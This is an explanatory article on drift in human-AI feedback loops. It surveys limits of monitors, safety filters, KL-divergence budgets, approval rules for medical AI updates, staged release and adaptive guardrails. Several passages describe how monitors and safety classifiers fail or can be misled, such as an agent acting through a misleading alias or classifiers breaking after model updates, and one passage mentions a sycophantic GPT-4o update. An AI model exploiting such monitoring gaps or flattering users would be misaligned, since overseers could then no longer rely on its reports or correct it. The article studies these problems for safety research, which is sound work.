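In one example, someone asks a coding agent to update a service that it can reach only through an alias. If the alias secretly points to a different service, the agent's inputs, actions and logs can look identical to those from updating the right one. The intensive-care records have the same problem, because a death nobody could have prevented looks the same as one that followed a false alarm.

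The proof is short, and the hard part is showing that the first premise holds for a real system. Li and colleagues say that engineers have to establish this separately for each one. If the record always differs when drift occurs, the theorem does not apply. It also rules out only a monitor that is right in every possible case, so several narrower guarantees survive:

- Outside information can settle the question if it separates every pair of runs that look alike. For the coding agent, a trustworthy record of the service's identity would do.
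- A statistical detector can still find specific kinds of drift at a known error rate, provided its assumptions about the data and the sampling hold.
- A monitor can decline to answer when the record is ambiguous.

According to a second theorem, no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether that system will keep its goal forever, because such a program would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. Engineers can simulate the kind of system the theorem covers to check whether it keeps its goal for a fixed number of steps.

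Nobody can certify the whole future in advance, so Li and colleagues also calculate how often to check. If each step is right with probability p, given that the earlier ones were, then L steps are all right with probability pᴸ. At p = 0.95, up to 13 steps in a row have at least a 50% chance of all being right. For a 90% chance, the operator has to check after every two steps.

Li and colleagues argue more broadly that AI systems serving people will always need human judgement to set and revise their goals. The first proof, however, does not show that a person has to do the checking. They accept that a sensor or a trusted database can supply the missing information. A human reviewer who reads only the agent's own report is in no better position than a monitor.

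### How many organisations look for drift

Nobody seems to have published a sound survey of how many organisations monitor for drift, although the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them. The nearest figures come from a study, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, of 86 AI agent systems in use across 26 fields. In 68% of the systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before someone intervenes, and 74% rely mainly on people to evaluate the results. The study did not measure how many organisations test whether those people still catch mistakes.

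## How can drift be kept within limits?

Operators who detect or expect drift can try to contain it by blocking individual actions that would lead to harm, limiting how far the system may move from a reference version, or weakening the feedback loop behind the change. All three methods rely on assumptions about people and the world, and drift can make those assumptions false.

### How a safety filter looks ahead

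A safety filter checks each action a system proposes and replaces any action after which it could no longer keep people safe. Engineers already use such filters in cars, aircraft and legged robots. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) propose extending them to chatbots and other AI systems that affect the world by influencing what people do.

The filter has to look ahead because an action can make an accident unavoidable before anything has visibly gone wrong. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards stopped traffic 100 metres away, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 90 metres to stop, so it is safe if it brakes now. If it waits one second, it has only 70 metres left and will crash even if it then brakes.

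A chatbot can make the same kind of mistake. In Bajcsy and Fisac's example, a child asks for help preparing food, and the chatbot suggests taking a bowl. The suggestion is harmless at the time, but the child may pick a metal bowl and put it in the microwave. A filter should change the advice to "a microwave-safe bowl" before that can happen.

To find such actions in advance, the filter needs four things:

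- The joint state combines the true state of the world (such as which bowls are in the kitchen), the person's beliefs and intentions, and the AI system's own representation of the situation. The AI system has direct access only to its own representation.
- The failure set contains every state that violates one of the person's critical needs, for example through injury or financial ruin. In practice the filter has to use the states in which the AI system judges that such a failure may have occurred.
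- The bound on human actions lists what the person might do in each situation. Designers can include everything a person could physically do, or leave out some behaviour, such as people knowingly hurting themselves.
- The worst-case game is a calculation with two players. The AI system chooses actions that keep it as far from failure as possible, while an imaginary opponent chooses the most damaging human actions that the bound allows.

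The game gives each situation a safety score, V, which is the smallest distance from failure the system will ever reach if both players do their best. A score of zero or more means the AI system can keep the person safe whatever the person does within the bound. In the car example, which has no second player, the score is 10 metres at first and −20 metres one second later.

The filter has three parts. A fallback policy is designed only to avoid failure, perhaps by telling the child to wait for an adult. A monitor predicts whether the fallback would still work after the AI system's proposed action. An intervention rule allows the action if the fallback is predicted to work and otherwise replaces it. A chatbot that always used its fallback would be safe but of little use, so the filter should intervene as rarely as safety allows.

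Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest drawing on rules that society sets, common sense that language models have learned, direct feedback from users (about an allergy, for instance), and needs that an AI system infers from a user's behaviour. As an anecdotal example, they gave GPT-4 a conversation in which a chatbot had told a child to microwave popcorn in a covered bowl, and GPT-4 pointed out that the bowl might not be microwave-safe.

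### What the guarantee depends on

Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem guarantees that if the monitor classifies the starting situation as safe under the fallback, the filtered system will never enter the failure set, whatever the AI system would otherwise have done. This guarantee holds only while people act within the bound and the AI system's model of the interaction is right, and it covers only failures that the AI system can recognise.

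Coevolution can undo these conditions. Suppose the car in the earlier example warns its driver and leaves the braking to them. Its designers assume that drivers start braking within one second of a warning, so the filter gives the warning 120 metres from the traffic, which allows 30 metres for the reaction and 90 for braking. After a year of relying on the warnings, drivers watch the road less and take two seconds to start braking. They now have only 60 metres left to brake and hit the traffic at about 17 metres per second (62 kilometres per hour), even though the brakes and the filter both work as designed.

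The designers could have assumed two seconds from the start and given the warning at 150 metres. Attentive drivers would then receive many warnings they did not need, and some would learn to ignore them. A wider bound makes the guarantee stronger but leaves the AI system fewer actions to choose from. If the bound includes everything a child might do in a kitchen, hardly any cooking advice will pass.

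The method can in principle handle slow changes in people, because the joint state includes the person's beliefs and the equations let the AI system's outputs alter them. Engineers could treat growing trust as part of the state and have the filter avoid situations where drivers have stopped watching the road. But they would need a reliable model of how trust grows over months, which nobody has. Bajcsy and Fisac say it is still an open problem to provide safety guarantees based on realistic models of people. They also expect that filters built from learned components will offer only statistical assurance for the foreseeable future.

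Until better models exist, an operator can test whether the bound holds. For example, the carmaker could measure reaction times every month and restrict the system as those times approach one second.

### Tests of safety filters

The strongest test with real people used simulated car racing. In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) had 83 people drive alone for five minutes, then in one of three groups for ten minutes, then alone for five more. During the middle session, 29 people had a new filter, 29 had a conventional filter that takes over at the last moment, and 25 had no help.

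The new filter picks the steering, throttle and brake settings closest to the driver's own that satisfy

Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x),

where V(x) is the safety score in the current situation x, Q(x, u) is the score after action u, and γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. If γ is 0.9, the score can fall by at most 10% per step. A score of 10 can fall to 9 and then to 8.1, but after 50 such steps it is still above zero.

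Drivers with the new filter had almost no failures and left the track significantly less often than drivers without help. Collisions with another car did not fall significantly. The new filter intervened for 30.3% of the session, compared with 19.7% for the conventional one. But its corrections were about 40% smaller on average, and drivers felt more in control.

Ten minutes with a filter is too short to show how driving habits change. Oh and colleagues warn that longer use may make drivers over-reliant and hold back their unaided skill. Smooth corrections could make this worse, because drivers may not feel how close they came to leaving the track, although arrows on the screen show each correction. The filter is also a neural network that learned its safety scores over three weeks of simulated driving, so its results are evidence only for this track and this car, and no proof backs them.

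In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a similar filter for AI agents that work through text. They trained a small language model to predict danger and suggest a safe alternative, then tested it in simulations.

| Setting | Comparison | Success without the filter | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a car past obstacles, from a text description | GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, prompted to do the same job | 39.5% | 77.3% |
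| Keeping a shopping cart under $50 | The same small model before training | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Advising a driver | The driver alone | 44.9% | 64.2% |
| Advising a driver who heeds only urgent advice | The driver alone | 26.4% | 41.6% |

In the steering task, a filter with access to the car's true position reached 85.2%, about eight points more than the filter that worked from text. The text-based filter failed in 18.8% of runs. Its monitor correctly identified 99% of the actions from which its fallback could recover, but only 56% of those from which it could not. The theorem requires a monitor that correctly predicts whether the fallback can recover, and this one greatly overestimated how often it could.

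The shopping result is based on eight carts. The filter handled seven, the untrained model handled five, and GPT-4o handled seven without special training.

The advice tests come closest to human-AI coevolution, but language models simulated the drivers. Pandya and colleagues also told the filter which manoeuvre was correct, so the tests measured only how well it could persuade the drivers. The filter intervened in 62% of steps with the ordinary driver, and with the other driver it stressed the danger and put its advice in capital letters. Real drivers warned that often would probably start to ignore the warnings, but the simulated drivers had fixed personalities.

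The steering experiments show why it helps to look several steps ahead. Pairing a monitor that checked only the next step with a separately trained recovery policy hardly improved the success rate, because the monitor detected danger too late. But training a filter to look further ahead requires a simulator that shows which actions end in harm, and no such simulator exists for deskilling or for a gradual change in someone's opinions. These filters also rely on a fixed definition of safety.

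### A budget for change

Operators can also limit how much the system changes, so that their old safety evidence remains roughly valid. To do this they need a measure of change, and a common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For two versions of a program, it is the average of

log(probability under the new version / probability under the old version)

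over the actions that the new version takes. It is zero if the two behave identically. If the old version braked in 50% of cases and the new one brakes in 60%, the divergence is 0.02. At 90% it is 0.37.

*Co-Alignment* (Li and Song, 2025) uses KL budgets to let a person and an AI system adapt to each other within limits. Each side has a starting policy and a budget for moving away from it. Training penalises a side that exceeds its budget, and the penalty grows for as long as the overrun lasts.

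A test of the method used an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles. The AI system moved through the grid but could see only the nine squares around it, while its human partner could see the whole map and send short messages. With the method, the pair reached the goal in 85.5% of attempts, compared with 70.3% when only the AI system adapted.

A neural network stood in for the human partner, and each attempt lasted at most 80 steps, so the result is weak evidence about people or slow change. The comparison system also lacked several other features, including a learned set of messages and an instructor, and any of these could explain the difference. When Li and Song varied the settings, the success rate was 6.25% with tight budgets and 15.6% with loose ones. None of their 15 variants exceeded 15.6%, and they do not explain why this is so far below 85.5%. The variants' success rates are all multiples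 of 1/32, which suggests that tight and loose budgets may differ by only three successes.

A budget for drift on the human side would also work differently with real people. A training program can penalise a neural network for changing, but a hospital cannot do that to its doctors. The hospital could instead measure how far the doctors' decisions had moved, and then change the AI system or the way doctors work with it.

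Even when everyone keeps to it, a budget limits only how much behaviour changes, not how much harm the change can do. Suppose an update raises the probability of a disastrous action from one in a million to one in a thousand. If everything else stays in proportion, the KL divergence is only about 0.006, less than a third of the divergence from braking in 60% of cases instead of 50%. A budget therefore needs to be combined with separate limits on the actions that matter most.

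### Small steps in one direction

Many small updates can together exceed any sensible limit, even if each one stays within it. For two normal distributions (bell curves) with a variance of 1, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between their means. Shifting the mean by 0.1 produces a divergence of 0.1²/2 = 0.005. After 50 such shifts in the same direction, the mean has moved by 5, and the divergence from the starting point is 5²/2 = 12.5. That is 2,500 times the divergence from a single shift, and the starting and final curves share only about 1% of their area.

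If each of the 50 shifts went in a random direction, the average divergence from the start would be only 0.25. A feedback loop is dangerous because it tends to push in the same direction every time. The racing filter also limits change step by step, but it measures every step against the fixed edge of the failure set.

Drug regulators call a version of this problem bio-creep. A new drug can be approved if a company shows that it is "not much worse" than the latest approved one, so after several rounds the approved drug can be much worse than the original. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for medical AI in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. An update could pass if it improved either sensitivity (the share of sick patients that a program finds) or specificity (the share of healthy patients that it clears) and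 worsened the other by no more than five percentage points.

In one simulation, every proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. In another, the proposals improved for a while, then alternately worsened and improved. The table shows the final sensitivity in each simulation.

| Approval rule | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then alternate |
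|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the original version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 |

Comparing each update with the latest version allowed sensitivity to fall by seven points in the first simulation. Comparing each update with the original version prevented this, but in the second simulation it allowed the program to lose much of its improvement, because an update only had to match the original. Requiring each update to match every earlier version worked well in both simulations.

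These simulations assume that patients stay the same. Feng and colleagues also tested the strictest rule in a simulation where the ranking of old and new versions kept changing. The proposed versions were worse on average but sometimes looked better when they were tested. Final sensitivity was 0.633 with the strictest rule and 0.773 for a program that never changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) likewise says that the statistical methods behind such rules control errors only if the data come from one unchanging source throughout.

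A fixed reference also becomes outdated. With a KL budget of 0.5 in the bell-curve example, the system can never move more than one unit from its starting point. If a new disease shifts the patients by three units, the system will stay at least two units behind. Somebody then has to move the reference. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the system fully every couple of years, with automatic rules in between. The reviewers would need evidence from outside the loop. If they adopted the current version as the new reference without it, the drift would continue in larger, less frequent steps.

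### Adding outside data

An operator can limit drift by reducing the loop gain (the factor by which a change grows on each trip around the feedback loop) instead of checking and correcting each action or update. One way is to include training data that the system has not influenced.

The length-of-stay example shows how much this can help. In the version where the forecast, θ, grows without limit, patients stay for 10 + 1.1θ days on average. Suppose the hospital hides the forecast for a share of its patients, who then stay for 10 days on average, and includes their records in the training data.

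| Share of patients without a forecast | Loop gain | Final forecast (days) | Final stay of the other patients (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | No limit | No limit |
| 10% | 0.99 | 1,000 | 1,110 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 83 | 102 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 22 | 34 |

With 10% outside data, the forecast settles, but at an absurd level. The hospital would need far more outside data for a sensible result, and the forecast would then be too low for the patients whose care it affects. Stopping staff from planning discharges around the forecast would be a better remedy here, because outside data only reduce the problem.

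Outside data, such as the CDC figures for Google Flu Trends and residents' reports in the policing model, have worked well in less extreme cases. But somebody has to collect the data, or withhold advice that might have helped. Data not influenced by AI also become scarcer as more people use AI systems.

### Leaving some decisions to chance

A program that always sends patrols where it predicts crime collects little data about other places. In the two-area policing example, when crime doubled in the area with 1% of patrols, officers recorded only one more crime there in 1,000 days. If the department split a tenth of its patrols at random between the two areas, the neglected area would get about 59 patrols over the same period, and officers would record about 6 crimes there, or 12 after the doubling. That difference is large enough to be worth investigating.

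The drawback is that about one patrol in 20 doesn't go where the program would have sent it. In medicine, this method may compromise a patient's treatment, so the ethical limits on experiments apply to it too.

### Updating more slowly

Updating a system less often leaves the loop gain unchanged but gives people more time to notice a problem. At a gain of 1.08, each retraining multiplies an error by 1.08. Monthly retraining therefore multiplies it by 2.5 in a year, while yearly retraining takes 12 years to do the same.

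Delaying good updates does harm. In another of Feng and colleagues' simulations, a program improved as it learned from more patients. Its average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.922 if the regulator approved every update, 0.825 under the strict rule and 0.574 if the program never changed. The programs that updated all ended at about 0.95, so the strict rule did its harm early on, when the older version missed some patients' illness. This simulation had no feedback loop, so it measures the harm caused by caution but not any harm that caution might prevent. In the intensive-care simulation, which did have a loop, the frozen model did better once doctors fully trusted the program.

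### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, some hospitals get the new version while others keep the old one. A new virus should affect both groups, so a difference between their results points to the update. Comparing results before and after an update cannot show whether the update or the virus changed them.

Small differences take a long time to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 1% to 1.5%, operators would need about 7,700 cases in each group. At 20 cases a day per group, that takes just over a year. The comparison also weakens if both groups' records train the next version, or if doctors move between hospitals. And a trial can measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI's user trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update did.

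Rollback means returning to an earlier version. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in about a day, which limited the harm from a fault that people had noticed quickly. Rollback works less well after slow drift, because it does not restore people's old habits. A hospital that rolls back a program also gets a version that engineers built for patients of several years ago and that nobody has tested with today's doctors and patients. If the hospital wants to be able to stop using the program, it has to keep its staff able to work without it and accept the time they will spend practicing.

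### Should safety measures keep adapting?

Since fixed references become outdated, some researchers want safety measures to keep learning. *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an immune system that learns from each infection. Its design has a fast model that screens inputs and outputs, a slower one that reasons about hard cases, and a "safety wind tunnel" in which a simulated attacker looks for weaknesses and a verifier judges the responses. The system uses new threats from everyday use to update all of these parts.

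There is some evidence that a fixed safeguard can fail when the model it relies on changes. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) examined safety classifiers that read another model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text. When the researchers shifted these numbers to imitate a model update, the classifiers began to fail at a shift of only 1% to 2%. At the largest shift, only 36% of the classifiers' high-confidence predictions were correct. The paper recommends retraining such classifiers with every model update.

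Sun and colleagues offer a short proof that adaptation can keep a system safe indefinitely. If the system starts out safe and every update to a safe system leaves it safe, it stays safe forever. The proof is valid, but it assumes that every update preserves safety, which is the point in doubt. If each update had a 99% chance of preserving safety, the chance that 100 updates in a row would all preserve it would be about 37%. The work is a position paper and reports no experiments.

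Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a system may become less safe as it adapts. They propose internal evaluators to guard against this, which they describe as imperfect but expect to improve within the same loop. But evaluators that learn from the loop can share its errors. For example, a safety model that learned from the intensive-care records would learn to treat fatal false alarms as correct.

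According to the October 2026 survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, updating a guardrail (a safeguard that screens a model's inputs or outputs) can change the evidence and evaluators used for later updates. Better detection today therefore does not show that the training examples were sound or that future versions will be safe.

Developers have to choose how much of a safeguard may change:

- *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail in commercial use that finds its own failures in live traffic and retrains on them, with minimal human confirmation. This shortens the delay before it can block a new attack, but it also leaves people fewer chances to catch a bad training example.
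- *LiSA* (2026) keeps the underlying guardrail fixed and adds lessons from occasional user reports without retraining it. The fixed part limits how far the whole can drift, but users do not report problems that they have stopped noticing.

Nobody knows whether fixed or adaptive safeguards are safer over many updates. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes an experiment that would help answer this. Researchers would start several copies of a system with the same safeguards, then keep the safeguards fixed in one copy, let them adapt in another, and in a third also revise the procedure that updates them. They would use independent checks to count violations, unnecessary refusals and successful corrections in later versions. Until someone runs this experiment over many updates, it seems wise to let safeguards adapt to new threats but keep the definition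 of failure and a set of test cases where the learning process cannot alter them.

### Who decides which changes are acceptable?

All of these methods require someone to distinguish harmful drift from adaptation that people need, and the two can look the same in the data. Feng and colleagues found that when conditions change often, even defining a bad update is difficult, because one that looks harmful this month may prove beneficial the next.

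Results from outside the feedback loop can sometimes show whether drift is acceptable. If doctors overrule a program less often but still catch as many planted errors as before, their growing trust is probably justified. In other cases, the answer depends on values. If a chatbot gradually persuades people to prefer brief, agreeable answers, they may see the change as an improvement while their friends see it as a loss. Li and Song recognise this problem in their own method, which can use a KL budget to cap an AI system's influence on how people think but doesn't determine what the cap should be.

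Developers, users and the AI system itself are each poorly placed to set the limits on drift alone. Developers understand the system best but profit when people use it more. Users know whether it helps them, but it may have changed their standards. If the system set its own limits, those limits could drift as it does. Public bodies and the people at risk could reasonably define which outcomes count as failures, while engineers design the filters and budgets that prevent them and independent reviewers decide when to update a reference version.

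Emergencies leave no time for review, so operators need the power to restrict or stop a system at once. They should need the reviewers' agreement to loosen a limit. Because this makes limits easier to impose than to loosen, a hospital could be left with an outdated program during an epidemic, when it most needs a new one. Every emergency restriction should therefore have a date by which the reviewers must confirm, change or lift it.
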